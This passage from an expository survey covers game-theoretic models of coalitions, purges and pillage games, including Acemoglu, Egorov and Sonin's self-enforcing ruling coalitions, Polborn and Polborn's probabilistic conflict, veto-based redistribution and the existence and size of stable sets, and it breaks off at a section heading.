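Exactly one rule satisfies these axioms, and one can calculate it by starting with the smallest groups. A single agent is always self-enforcing. For a larger group X, the candidates are the smaller coalitions that are both winning within X and self-enforcing. If there are none, the whole of X rules. Otherwise, the least powerful candidate rules. The definition refers to itself only through smaller groups, so it is not circular in the way that the definition of a stable set is.

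The ruling coalition is *generically* unique, meaning that only one coalition can rule unless two different coalitions have exactly the same power. If three agents are equally strong, any two of them may rule. Ties prevent a unique prediction in this theory, whereas Jordan's stable allocations depend on them. Convention also plays no part in choosing the outcome, because the distribution of power determines who rules.

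### Three societies

Let agents A, B and C have powers 3, 4 and 5. If all three rule together, they get 3/12, 4/12 and 5/12 of the wealth. Any two of them could remove the third. B and C, for example, could remove A, which would raise B's share from 1/3 to 4/9. But C would then hold 5 of the remaining 9 units of power and could remove B. In every pair, the stronger partner has a majority of the pair's power, so the weaker partner refuses to take part. Since no agent has a majority alone, nobody is purged.

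A similar fear protected the third agent's quarter at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) in Jordan's game, where the loot made the strongest partner dangerous. In this case, C becomes dangerous to B because A is no longer there to help B resist.

Now add agent D, with power 10. Total power is 22, so a winning coalition needs more than 11, and D cannot win alone. D is stronger than any two of the others combined, so every coalition of two or three that includes D would end with D ruling alone, and nobody wants to join one. A, B and C together have 12, which is enough to win, and they already know that none of them would be purged afterwards. They remove D, the strongest agent, and A's share rises from 3/22 to 3/12.

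If D has power 13 instead, the total is 25 and D holds more than half of it. A, B and C have only 12 together, so every winning coalition contains D. The least powerful of these is D alone, so D takes everything.

### Where mutual fear stops working

The recursive rule also gives the result for other values of D's power. The table keeps the powers of A, B and C at 3, 4 and 5 and omits exact ties.

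| D's power | Who rules | D's share of the wealth |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | A, B and C | 0 |
| between 1 and 5 | A, B and D | D's power ÷ (D's power + 7) |
| between 5 and 12 | A, B and C | 0 |
| above 12 | D | 1 |

D loses everything with power 11.9 but owns everything with power 12.1, which is just over half of society's total power. With less than half, D needs partners but frightens them all away. Once D has more than half, it needs nobody, so it no longer matters who fears whom. By the same logic, machines that could replace human partners would take their owner past half without the owner having to win anybody's trust.

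Below the boundary, extra power can hurt an agent. D does better with 4.5 units than with 10, because A and B prefer a partner with 4.5 to C, who has 5. D then gets 4.5/11.5, about 39% of the wealth. With 10 units, D would gain by destroying more than half of its weapons, provided the others could see this and knew it could not rearm. Acemoglu and colleagues point out this incentive to disarm. They also prove that extra power can hurt an agent who was already the strongest. With five agents of powers 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21, the strongest belongs to the ruling coalition, but if its power rises from 21 to 40, the agents with 10, 15 and 20 combine to remove it.

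Mutual fear does not protect everybody. A, B and C fear one another just as much when D has power 10, yet they purge D because the group that remains is safe for all of its members. An outsider survives only if its enemies would not be safe from one another after removing it. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, give an example with powers 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker agents together outweigh the strongest, 21 to 20, but the agent with 11 would then be stronger than the other two combined. Those two therefore decline to join, and all four agents stay in power. If the powers are 20, 9, 8 and 4, the three weaker agents still have 21 between them, but none of them could dominate the other two, so they remove the strongest agent. The strongest agent has the same power in both cases, so its safety depends on how evenly its rivals are matched.

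### How fragile the outcome is

Small enough changes in power leave the ruling coalition unchanged, except at ties. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that adding newcomers with very little power does not change it. In this respect the theory is more robust than Jordan's. But as a society approaches a boundary where the ruling coalition changes, the shift in power it can tolerate shrinks to zero, and crossing the boundary has the largest possible consequences.

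Changes in membership are more destabilizing. Under majority rule, a self-enforcing coalition stops being self-enforcing whenever it gains or loses a single member. If A dies of natural causes in the society with powers 3, 4 and 5, C removes B. If a newcomer of any power joins the same three, the expanded group contains a self-enforcing majority, so at least one member is purged. Two self-enforcing coalitions also cannot merge safely, because the stronger would purge the weaker.

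When agents are nearly equal in power, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are self-enforcing. A group of four contains three agents who can safely remove the fourth. In a group of seven, a majority needs at least four members, but groups of four, five or six would each shrink to three after the purge. Enough of the potential purgers foresee this to keep all seven together. But if one of the seven dies, three of the remaining six can take over.

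### Reaching the outcome by proposals and votes

The axioms don't describe how the agents reach the result, so Acemoglu and colleagues also describe a game played in rounds. A randomly chosen agent proposes a coalition, and its proposed members vote. If those in favour hold more than the fraction α of the power still in the game, everybody outside the coalition leaves for good. Each survivor's payoff falls by a tiny amount, and a new round begins. If the proposal fails, another randomly chosen agent proposes a coalition. The game ends when the remaining agents vote to keep their group as it is or run out of proposers. They then divide the wealth.

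Some equilibria of this game are implausible. If everybody votes against every proposal, no single agent can change the result by voting differently, so A, B and C might fail to remove D only because each expects the others to vote no. The economists rule this out by working backwards from the last stage. At each stage, an agent's vote must serve that agent at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do at that stage. With this restriction and no ties, the ruling group is always the one the axioms select. It takes power after at most one purge, because agents who expected to lose in a second purge would have blocked the first.

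Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same coalition a third way, as the core of a cooperative game in which only self-enforcing groups can distribute the wealth. They concede that it may not be surprising that the three results agree, since all three versions impose the same power and self-enforcement requirements. But the agreement shows that the result does not depend on one particular voting procedure.

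All three versions assume that agents cannot bind themselves. If A and B could merge permanently into a single party, their 7 units would beat C's 5, and A would have nothing to fear from B. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when agents can form such parties before the game begins, the least powerful winning coalition always takes over. The restraint among A, B and C therefore depends on distrust, and anything that lets two of them trust each other endangers the third.

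A rule intended to prevent purges can cause one. Suppose A, B and C have power 3, 4 and 5, and removing a member takes 58% of the group's power instead of a simple majority. A and B together hold 7/12 of the power, or 58.3%, so they can remove C. B would then hold 4/7 of the remaining power, or 57.1%, which is too little to remove A. A can therefore safely join B, and they purge C. Under a simple majority, B could remove A next, so A would not join B and C would keep its place.

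### When the prize is rank

Piccione and Razin (2009), in *Coalition formation under power relations*, studied agents who care only about their position in society and never leave the game. The agents divide into coalitions, and this division, called a *social order*, determines everyone's rank. Members of a stronger coalition rank above members of a weaker one, and within a coalition the stronger individual ranks higher.

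In an example with seven agents, numbered from strongest to weakest, their powers are so similar that a larger coalition always beats a smaller one. One stable social order puts agents 1, 3, 5 and 7 in the top coalition, while agent 2 ranks only fifth despite being the second strongest. Agents 3, 5 and 7 could move up by expelling agent 1, but the table shows why they do not.

| Stage | Coalitions, strongest first | Ranking from the top |
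|---|---|---|
| The original order | {1, 3, 5, 7}, {2, 6}, {4} | 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 6, 4 |
| Agents 3, 5 and 7 expel agent 1 | {3, 5, 7}, {2, 6}, {1}, {4} | 3, 5, 7, 2, 6, 1, 4 |
| Agent 1 allies with 2, 4 and 6 | {1, 2, 4, 6}, {3, 5, 7} | 1, 2, 4, 6, 3, 5, 7 |

Each rebel gains one place and then loses four, ending three places below where it began. The original order is stable because every move that benefits all its participants provokes a lasting response that leaves at least one of them worse off than before. Under this definition, a stable order always exists, but the core can be empty, and it always is when seven or more agents have nearly equal power.

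Piccione and Razin guarantee existence partly by excluding the rebels from the immediate retaliation. The exclusion matters because a robber in the majority game of 1944 could profit by changing sides. They consider it natural when the retaliation is meant as punishment. They acknowledge the standard objection that agents should look further ahead, to the final order, and do not claim to have answered it.

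The order in the table is stable for a wider range of powers than the example suggests. Piccione and Razin ask which orders remain stable whatever the relative strengths of coalitions, as long as the individual ranking stays the same and combining two stronger groups gives a stronger whole. The order is almost unique, since only the placement of the weakest agents can vary. The odd-numbered agents form the top coalition, the remaining agents are renumbered, and the next coalition forms in the same way. Every coalition in such an order is stronger than all the coalitions below it combined.

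These orders depend heavily on their leaders. If agent 1 disappears, agents 2, 4 and 6 form the new top coalition, while the former rulers split into {3, 7} and {5}. If the weakest agent disappears, the rest of the order stays the same.

Here too the decisive agent matters, because a stable order can rank everybody by individual strength if and only if agent 1 is stronger than all the others combined. Otherwise, the others can unite against agent 1 and each move up a place. Piccione and Razin call their framework too abstract to fit particular historical cases. Its agents would also accept any loss of wealth for a higher rank. Still, the result suggests that the threshold at half of total power does not depend on wealth being the prize.

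### When the stronger side may lose

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the stronger side always wins. Polborn and Polborn drop this assumption for groups of three. In their model, attackers with combined power a defeat defenders with combined power d with probability

aʳ / (aʳ + dʳ).

A larger exponent r makes the stronger side more likely to win, and as r grows without limit, its chance of winning approaches certainty, as in the 2006 model. At r = 1, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the power, so on average it neither gains nor loses by fighting. Polborn and Polborn regard values above 1 as more realistic. At those values, the stronger of two survivors always attacks the weaker, because its chance of taking everything exceeds its peaceful share.

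The threshold is still one half after this change. With r = 2, an agent with 60% of the power defeats the other two together with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), about 69%. This exceeds the 60% of the wealth that it gets in peace, so it attacks. An agent with 40% of the power would win only about 31% of the time, so it does not attack a united opposition.

Mutual fear deters purges much less well below the threshold than it did before. Suppose A, B and C again have powers 3, 4 and 5 and peaceful shares of 25%, 33% and 42%. When r = 2, B and C together defeat A with probability 90%. C then attacks B, and B wins with probability 16/41, or 39%. B's chance of winning everything is therefore about 35%, slightly more than its peaceful share, so B joins the purge even though it knows that C will attack it next and probably win.

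When r = 4, B's chance under the same plan falls to 29%, so B refuses. But Polborn and Polborn also let an agent start a fight without anybody's agreement. Suppose B attacks C. A can no longer stay at peace, because whoever wins will attack A next. A's chance of surviving to take everything is 15% if it stays out and 19% if it fights beside B, so A joins, which raises B's own chance to 60%. A would have rejected this alliance if B had proposed it in peacetime, when A could expect 25%.

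These attacks become more common as fighting becomes more predictable. When r exceeds about 20, practically no division of power among three agents is peaceful. Peace is possible only for intermediate values of r and in a small region of power distributions, mostly where the two weaker agents together have barely more power than the strongest. So the safety of A, B and C in the 2006 model depends on the rule that a purge begins only when enough agents agree to it. If one agent can force the others to choose sides, they are not safe just because the stronger side is almost certain to win.

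Polborn and Polborn assume that agents do not mind risk and that fighting destroys nothing. Dislike of risk would favour peace, but the effect of destruction is less obvious. With power shares of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 and r = 2.2, nobody attacks if fighting destroys nothing, because the middle agent would defend the weakest for fear of being next. If fights between well-matched sides destroy much of the prize, however, the two strongest agents would keep the peace with each other once the weakest was gone. The middle agent then has no reason to defend the weakest, and the strongest can remove it.

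Their main historical example is the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin first sided with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky. He then broke with them and expelled them with help from Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, whom he drove from the politburo by 1930. Under the 2006 model, this sequence should not happen, because the later victims would have refused to join the earlier purges. Stalin's partners may have taken a calculated gamble, as B does when r = 2, or they may have misjudged him. Polborn and Polborn note that few observers in 1924 would have picked him as the most powerful man in the politburo. Rulers still face the problem, and Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, list the breakdown of a ruler's support coalition among the internal threats to nondemocratic regimes.

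### Agents without a veto

*Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2017) uses a bargaining model to show that property can become less safe when more people have the right to veto changes that hurt them. A veto protects the person who holds it. Agents without a veto also protect one another, because each expects to suffer later if they help to rob someone in the same position, but a new veto can destroy this mutual protection.

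Suppose three agents hold (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), any change needs two votes, and agent 1 has a veto. Agents do not oppose a change if they would lose nothing from it, and they care mainly about their final holdings. Agent 1 offers to split agent 3's property with agent 2, which would give (0.55, 0.45, 0). Agent 3 would then have nothing left to lose and would let agent 1 take everything from agent 2. Agent 2 foresees this and votes against the split.

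The protection extends only to equal amounts. At (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), agent 1 can take the 0.2 that agent 2 holds beyond agent 3's amount, and agent 3 will not oppose it. The result is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), where agents 2 and 3 again have reason to defend each other. In the general model, Diermeier and colleagues find that stable societies divide into classes whose members have equal wealth and protect one another from redistribution.

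If agent 2 also has a veto and the allocation again starts at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), agents 1 and 2 can take all of agent 3's property and split it. Neither has to worry about the next round, because each can block any change that would hurt it. A constitutional court that protected only some people's property could do similar harm to everyone else.

Requiring more votes can also expose an agent who would be safe under a lower requirement. Suppose that agent 1 has a veto and 0.4 of the wealth, while agents 2, 3 and 4 have 0.2 each. If agent 1 needs only one other vote, nobody will help it rob agent 4, since agent 4 would then supply the vote for robbing the other two. If agent 1 needs two other votes, agents 2 and 3 can safely help. Agent 4's vote will not be enough for a later attack on them, and neither will help rob the other, for the same reason as in the smaller society.

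In *Endogenous Property Rights*, an earlier version of the work, Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin therefore predict that wealth among people without a veto should be more equal where the voting requirement is lower. They also note a drawback of mutual protection. If an agent's safety depends on being as rich as its neighbours, an investment that makes it richer may also make it a target, so members of a class may need to invest together.

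Salvatore Nunnari is less optimistic about what the weaker agents can achieve. In *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* (2021), he models a committee that repeatedly divides a fixed sum. One member has a veto, and each division stays in force until the committee agrees on another. The veto player's share eventually comes arbitrarily close to the whole sum, whatever the initial division. This takes longer when members are more patient, but it still happens. Nunnari also ran laboratory experiments and reports that they support his main predictions.

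## When stable allocations exist, and what unequal power does to them, 2009 to 2023

The ruling coalition defined by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin always exists, because one can work it out for single agents first and then for larger coalitions. But some of Jordan's pillage games have no stable set. His finiteness theorem shows that any stable set contains only finitely many allocations, but in 2006 nobody knew whether a game could have several stable sets. If a stable set is to count as a norm, a society can choose among several by convention, but it has no standard to adopt when there are none.

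### How large a standard can be

Kerber and Rowat used Ramsey theory, which shows that any large enough structure contains an orderly part, to turn Jordan's theorem into a numerical limit on the size of a stable set. They represent each allocation in the set as a dot, join every pair of dots with a line, and colour each line according to which agents are on opposite sides when wealth shifts from one allocation to the other. With three agents there are six colours: three for contests between two agents while the third keeps its share, and three for contests of one agent against the other two. If all the lines among four dots had the same colour, the four allocations would form a sequence in which the same agents gained at every step, which Jordan's argument rules out. Ramsey's theorem guarantees four such dots once the total number of dots is large enough, so a stable set must contain fewer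 allocations than that number.

This limit is very loose. Saxton (2011), in *Strictly monotonic multidimensional sequences and stable sets in pillage games*, gives formulas that place the critical number for six colours between 729 and about 13 billion. He found a better limit by using the fact that allocations are points in space, so the colours of the lines are not independent. His limit for n agents is 3^(2ⁿ − 1), or 2,187 for three agents, and a separate argument lowers the three-agent limit to 27.

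That argument sets aside the three allocations in which one agent owns everything. Among the rest, take a sequence in which agent 2 loses at every step while agents 1 and 3 both gain. If agents 1 and 3 can overpower agent 2 even when it owns everything, they can impose any such step, so the stable set cannot contain even two allocations related in this way. If they cannot, (0, 1, 0) is in the core and therefore in the stable set. Adding it to the front of a sequence of three would create a forbidden sequence of four, so the sequence has at most two allocations. One can then keep at least half of the allocations so that no two differ in this way. Doing the same for agents 1 and 3 leaves at least an eighth of the allocations, and any two of these give some agent the same share. A stable set can contain at most three allocations like that, so the total is at most 3 + 8 × 3 = 27.

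For larger groups, the upper limits on the size of a stable set are very large, and internal stability alone will not lower them much. For seven agents, Saxton constructed a list of 59,049 allocations and gave each coalition a strength at each one, so that no allocation on the list dominates another. He could not determine whether these strengths can be extended to all other allocations so that the list is a complete stable set.

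So far, wealth has been a single good. With several goods, and agents who prefer more of each, a stable set may be infinite, but Jordan's reasoning still shows that it has at least one dimension fewer than the set of all allocations, which has m(n − 1) dimensions for m goods and n agents. For example, when two agents divide two goods, the possible allocations form a square. A stable set cannot contain a sequence of four allocations in which agent 1 gets more of both goods at every step, so it may include curves across the square but cannot fill any area within it.

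### Three agents with the same abilities

Rowat and Kerber got a much sharper result for three agents by adding three axioms to Jordan's:

- Anonymity: strength depends on how many members a coalition has and what they own, not on who they are.
- Continuity: a very small change in wealth makes only a very small change in strength.
- Responsiveness: an agent who has any strength alone makes every coalition it joins strictly stronger.

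A game that satisfies these axioms has at most one stable set, which contains at most 15 allocations. The wealth-is-power, strength-in-numbers and Cobb–Douglas power functions all satisfy them. The champion function does not, because a poorer ally adds nothing to the power of a coalition's strongest member.

The proof is easy when the core is empty. Between two agents, anonymity means that the richer one wins. Two agents always beat one, because with an empty core even an agent who owns everything is weaker than the other two together. These two rules settle every comparison, so all anonymous three-agent games with an empty core are the same game and share one stable set, which consists of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and its permutations.

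If the core is not empty, it contains the three *tyrannical* allocations, Jordan's name for those in which one agent owns everything. The allocations at which agent 1 is exactly as strong as agents 2 and 3 together form a line across the triangle of allocations. On one side of this line, agent 1 can take everything, so no stable set includes those allocations. On the line itself, agents 2 and 3 can hold agent 1 off, but the richer of the two can still rob the poorer. Dominance ranks the allocations within each half of the line in a single order, so a stable set can include only the top allocation from each half. It may also include the midpoint, where agents 2 and 3 are evenly matched. Each agent's line therefore contributes at most three allocations. In the remaining region, in the middle of the triangle, dominance works as it does when the core is empty, which adds at most three more. A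 stable set can thus contain at most 3 + 9 + 3 = 15 allocations, and Rowat and Kerber give a power function, built from a sine wave, that reaches this bound.

The same proof gives a procedure for finding the stable set. One step, deciding whether each half of the line has a top, determines whether a stable set exists. That step has to be done separately for each game, without a general formula.

### When no standard exists

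Suppose each agent's strength is its wealth plus 0.2. Agent 1 is as strong as the other two combined when it owns 0.6, since 0.6 + 0.2 equals 0.4 + 0.4. Suppose also that agents 2 and 3 own 0.3 and 0.1. Agent 2 can rob agent 3 to reach (0.6, 0.35, 0.05), and then (0.6, 0.39, 0.01). But if agent 2 takes the last 0.01, agent 3 has nothing left to lose and stands aside. Agent 1, with a strength of 0.8, then takes everything from agent 2, whose strength is only 0.6.

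So agent 2 must leave agent 3 something, but there is no smallest positive amount to leave. Whatever amount a standard specified, an allocation that left agent 3 less would dominate it. No other allocation in the standard could dominate that one in turn, because agent 1 can block any change that costs it wealth, and an accepted allocation cannot give agent 1 more than 0.6, since agent 1 would then take everything. Therefore, no stable set exists.

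This happens because agents 2 and 3 have strength that does not come from wealth. When power comes only from wealth, an ally with no wealth has no strength to contribute, and a robber loses nothing by taking everything the ally has. Here an agent with no wealth is still strong enough to matter, but under Jordan's definition it has no reason to fight.

For strength in numbers with three agents, no stable set exists for any v strictly between 0 and 1. At v = 1, a stable set exists, consisting of the three tyrannical allocations and the three in which two agents own half each.

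A society without a stable set is not necessarily in constant turmoil. In the example, (1, 0, 0) is still in the core, so an agent who owned everything would keep it. But the society has no consistent shared belief, in the sense of Nisan's two rules, about which allocations would last. Everyone can see that agent 3 has to keep something, but no particular amount can be defended as the minimum. If wealth came in indivisible coins, this line would have a last allocation, which leaves agent 3 a single coin. The lack of a stable set may therefore come partly from treating wealth as infinitely divisible.

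A society could also fall back on a weaker requirement, which Rowat and Kerber describe as self-protection. A set of accepted allocations meets it if, whenever an outside allocation dominates an accepted one, some accepted allocation dominates the outside one. The core always meets this requirement. However, some outside allocations may neither dominate an accepted allocation nor be dominated by one, and self-protection gives no basis for ruling these out.

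### The outsider's share in the majority pillage game

In the majority game of 1944, a discriminatory stable set could guarantee agent 3 a share of 0.2. The majority pillage game (strength in numbers with v above 1) removes this guarantee because wealth breaks ties.

The old standard allowed agents 1 and 2 to divide the other 0.8 in any way, because neither could rob the other. Now the richer of the two can rob the poorer, so agent 1 can move from (0.56, 0.24, 0.2) to (0.8, 0, 0.2) without help. Of these divisions, a stable set can contain only (0.8, 0, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0, 0.8, 0.2).

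Three acceptable divisions are too few to hold agent 3 to its share of 0.2. Suppose agent 3 has taken more and the allocation is (0.42, 0.1, 0.48). Under the 1944 solution, agents 1 and 2 would have taken back the extra 0.28, split it evenly and settled at (0.56, 0.24, 0.2). That division is no longer acceptable, and each of the three that remain would make agent 1 or agent 2 worse off. So the two never agree on a response, and agent 3 keeps the extra. Agent 3's guarantee depended on a limit to what it could take, and that limit depended on agents 1 and 2 being able to share the proceeds in many different ways without fear of each other.

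The only stable set left is the one in which two agents take half each. Convention or history can still determine which two, but the third agent can no longer get anything.

Jordan and Obadia proved in *Stable sets in majority pillage games* that, in larger groups, a *symmetric* stable set, which treats all agents alike, exists only when the number of agents is odd. It contains the equal splits among the smallest possible majority. For five agents, these are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0) and its permutations.

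Comparing five agents with four suggests why. Among five, suppose agents 1 and 2 rob agent 3, moving from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0). Agent 3 can then join the two who already had nothing, and together they outnumber the robbers and move to (0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Among four, the same robbery leads from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) to (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), but the victim has only one potential ally, and the two robbers defeat them because they are richer. Equal splits among three are therefore not a stable set, and the theorem rules out every other symmetric candidate too. If four identical agents have a stable set at all, it must treat some of them differently for reasons unrelated to their strength.

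### Agents of unequal strength

Real contestants are rarely identical. Kerber and colleagues mention two situations with three agents, the Three Kingdoms period in China (220 to 280) and the division of equity among a company's founders. They wanted a version of the theory that could be tested on such cases, so their power functions add each agent's own fixed strength to its wealth.

In these games, the core never includes an allocation with more than two owners, regardless of the number of agents. It can include tyrannical allocations. It can also include allocations in which two owners are equally strong, but only if every other agent has a fixed strength of zero, because an agent with any strength would give the advantage to whichever owner it joined. For three agents, this leaves eight possible cores, ranging from the empty set to the six allocations in the core of the "wealth is power"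 game.

In a balanced pair, the agent with more fixed strength owns less. If agents 1 and 2 have fixed strengths of 1.2 and 0.8 and agent 3 has none, the balanced allocation is (0.3, 0.7, 0), where each owner's power is 1.5. It belongs to the game's only stable set, together with (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

If the core is empty, unequal strength doesn't change the stable set until the inequality passes a limit, beyond which no stable set exists. With fixed strengths of 2, 1.8 and 1.5, the stable set is still (1/2, 1/2, 0) and its permutations, as for equal agents, and the strongest agent gets no larger share. This set is stable only if the weakest agent, holding half, can defend itself against the strongest, holding nothing. Here each has a power of 2, so the weakest can just defend itself. If its fixed strength falls to 1.4, the strongest agent can rob it, and no stable set exists. Kerber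 and colleagues prove that the limit is always a difference of 1/2 between the fixed strengths of the strongest and weakest agents.

When all three agents have some fixed strength, a stable set exists in only three cases: the core is empty and the difference in strength is within this limit, all three fixed strengths equal 1, or one agent is strong enough to take everything at any allocation. None of these stable sets includes an allocation in which all three agents own something.

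### Two strong agents and a weak one

Agent 3 lost its protected quarter in the earlier example, where agents 1 and 2 each had a fixed strength of 1 and agent 3 had none. If agents 1 and 2 have 1.5 each, the stable set is the same:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2, 0).

To see that these three dominate everything else, take any other allocation.

- If agent 1 owns more than 1/2, it is stronger than agents 2 and 3 together. The fixed strengths of agents 1 and 2 cancel out, and agent 1 has more wealth than the rest combined. It takes everything. The same holds for agent 2.
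- If agents 1 and 2 each own less than 1/2, their combined power is at least 3, while agent 3's is at most 1. They take all of agent 3's wealth and end up with 1/2 each.
- If agent 1 owns exactly 1/2 and agent 2 owns less, agent 2 has a power of at least 1.5 and agent 3 has at most 0.5. Agent 2 robs agent 3 alone and also ends up with 1/2.

At (1/2, 1/2, 0), the two owners are evenly matched and agent 3 adds nothing to either side. At a tyrannical allocation, the owner can resist everyone else. All three allocations are therefore in the core, meaning that no allocation dominates them, so the set they form is the only stable set.

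Agent 3 gets no benefit from the rivalry between the other two because its support adds so little power. Even if it owned half of the wealth, it would bring less power to an alliance than either strong agent would with no wealth.

The same stable set applies whenever the two fixed strengths are equal and above 1/2. The results are stranger for smaller values. The table compares this case with one where only agent 1 has the fixed strength s.

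| Fixed strength s | Agents 1 and 2 both have it | Only agent 1 has it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nine allocations, as under wealth is power | the same nine |
| above 0 and below 1/3 | no stable set | no stable set |
| from 1/3 to below 1/2 | no stable set | six allocations, one of which leaves everybody something |
| exactly 1/2 | the three allocations above and (0, 0, 1) | six, as in the row above |
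| above 1/2 and below 1 | the three allocations above | six, as in the row above |
| exactly 1 | the three allocations above | the tyrannical allocations and (0, 1/2, 1/2) |
| above 1 | the three allocations above | (1, 0, 0) |

At s = 0, agent 3 can keep a quarter. Giving agents 1 and 2 even a slight advantage removes that allocation from the theory, long before they are strong enough to take everything from agent 3 regardless of what it owns. Suppose s = 0.1 and agent 1 owns 1/2, so that agents 2 and 3 together are just able to hold it off. If agent 3 owns more than 0.3, leaving agent 2 with less than 0.2, it can rob agent 2. But it must leave agent 2 something, because an agent 2 with nothing would stand aside while agent 1 took everything. As before, there is no smallest amount to leave, though here the weak agent is the robber.

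When a single agent is strong, the others can hold more wealth in a stable allocation. Equal division is not stable under "wealth is power", but it is stable if s = 1/3, because agent 1 then has a power of 2/3 and the other two, with 1/3 each, can match it together. As s rises, the weak agents need more wealth to match agent 1, whose share of the allocation with three owners falls to (1 − s)/2. At s = 0.9 the division is (0.05, 0.475, 0.475). Once s passes 1, agent 1 is decisive and owns everything. For all lower values of s, the stable set also contains (1, 0, 0), so the theory does not predict that society will arrive at the division that favours the weak. Even at that division, a slightly larger share would let agent 1 take everything.

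A stable allocation leaves all three agents with something only when everybody has a fixed strength of zero or when one agent has a fixed strength from 1/3 to just below 1. Kerber and colleagues think this may be because the power function simply adds wealth and strength. They suggest a function in which each agent contributes the square root of its wealth plus a fixed amount.

Small fortunes then count for relatively more, so two allies are strongest when they are equally rich. The strongest agent therefore has an interest in equality between its opponents. If the fixed amount is 0.1 for everyone, agent 1's power equals the combined power of the others at about (0.57, 0.43, 0), and also at (0.72, 0.14, 0.14), where agent 1 is much richer. Agents 1 and 3 both gain by moving from the first allocation to the second, and together they can overpower agent 2. The allocation on the line where the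 two weaker agents are equally rich now ranks highest, so a stable set can include it.

Rowat and Kerber solved this game for equal fixed strengths between 0 and 1. When each player's fixed strength is 0.1, the stable set consists of the three tyrannical allocations plus (0.72, 0.14, 0.14), (0.43, 0.43, 0.14) and the permutations of these two. Six of the nine allocations leave everybody something. The protection of the weak in pillage games therefore depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its military value, which is an empirical matter that the theory does not determine.

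### Several standards for one distribution of force

With three agents and fixed strengths added to wealth, a game has one stable set or none, so the agents have no choice of standard to settle by convention. Mackenzie and colleagues showed that with four agents, a game can have more than one stable set. Their example is the game described earlier, in which a strong agent can take everything except at four special allocations.

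The strong agent has a fixed strength of 10. Each weak agent can have a fixed strength of 1, so even with all the wealth, the three together have at most 3 × 1 + 1 = 4. But at the special allocations, each has a strength of 3 when all three act together. If they hold all the wealth, their total is 3 × 3 + 1 = 10, just enough to resist. In one version of the game, the weak agents own the following shares.

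| Allocation | Weak agent 1 | Weak agent 2 | Weak agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Two weak agents can always rob the third, so dominance forms a cycle in which A dominates D, D dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A. A and B do not dominate each other, and neither do C and D. There are therefore exactly two stable sets, one containing A and B and the other containing C and D. Both also contain the allocation in which the strong agent owns everything.

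The two standards differ mainly in whether weak agent 1 is entitled to 0.10 or 0.45, and force does not determine which one applies. A norm can therefore settle the matter, but it affects only how the weak agents divide what they can hold, because the strong agent's tyranny is in the stable set under every convention.

The number of stable sets grows with the number of agents. If one strong agent faces several separate groups of three, each group can settle on either of its two standards regardless of what the others do. With n agents, this gives 2 to the power (n − 1)/3 stable sets, so there are four with seven agents and 1,024 with 31. When the groups overlap, one group's choice can restrict another's. Mackenzie and colleagues built a game with two overlapping groups that has exactly three stable sets.

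How seriously to take these games depends on the special allocations. The jump in strength from 4 to 10 is not essential, because Mackenzie and colleagues also have a version in which the weak agents' strength rises smoothly as their wealth approaches one of the four divisions. But the weak agents still match the strong agent only at exactly those divisions, and nothing in the model explains why those divisions should make them strong. People might fight harder for a division they consider right, but then the norm would already be part of the power function, and the stable set would not explain where it came from.

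With more than one good, a game can have two stable sets with only three agents. Suppose one good, such as guns, contributes more to strength than another, such as butter. In an example from Mackenzie and colleagues, two weak agents can each hold either a bundle that is mostly butter or one with more guns, and both prefer the butter. Whoever has the guns is stronger and can force an exchange, but the other agent then has the guns and can force the exchange back. Each allocation therefore dominates the other, which is impossible with a single good. A strong third agent can take everything except at these two allocations, where the weak agents can resist. The game has two stable sets, each containing one of these allocations and the allocation in which the strong agent owns everything. A convention about which weak agent gets the butter can therefore last even though the other weak agent is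 always strong enough to overturn it.

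## Whether restraint survives when agents look ahead

A weak agent who could seize the butter has a reason to leave it alone only if it expects the other agent to take it back. The conventions in these models therefore rely on foresight, yet the definition of a stable set tests each move only by its immediate result. Harsanyi (1974) objected in *An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition* that the definition neglects how later moves can upset an allocation that looks stable.

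Dutta and Vartiainen (2020), in *Coalition formation and history dependence*, illustrate the objection with a coalition that can move from allocation x to allocation y, although one of its members would gain nothing at y. A one-step theory predicts that the coalition will stay at x. But suppose a stable allocation z dominates y, and every member of the coalition prefers z to x. The coalition should then move to y and let others move on to z.

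Allocation z *indirectly dominates* x if a chain of moves leads from x to z, and each coalition in the chain can make its move and all its members prefer z to the allocation they move from. A *farsighted stable set* satisfies the two conditions for a stable set, with indirect dominance in place of ordinary dominance.

Foresight can also remove a reason to move. In the majority game of 1944, after agents 1 and 2 rob agent 3 of its 0.2, agent 3 recruits one of them, who ends up with 0.8 while the other is left with nothing. The prospect of being recruited has to attract both robbers, because the robbery needs both. If both expect agent 3 to recruit agent 1, agent 2 refuses to take part. If they think agent 3 is equally likely to recruit either, each can expect 0.4 on average, which it already has. Both have a reason to start only if each believes it will be the one recruited, and one of them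 must be wrong.

The protected share of 0.2 therefore survives in that game even when agents look ahead, but they still have to agree on 0.2 rather than some other amount.

Ray and Vohra (2015), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, set out to repair a flaw in Harsanyi's own definition. Harsanyi kept the old assumption that a coalition able to secure its own shares may also decide how outsiders divide the rest. This does little harm when only one move counts, because the coalition compares only its own shares. In a chain of moves, however, the coalition could give outsiders whatever amounts would lead them to take the next step it wanted.

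### How foresight costs the third agent its quarter

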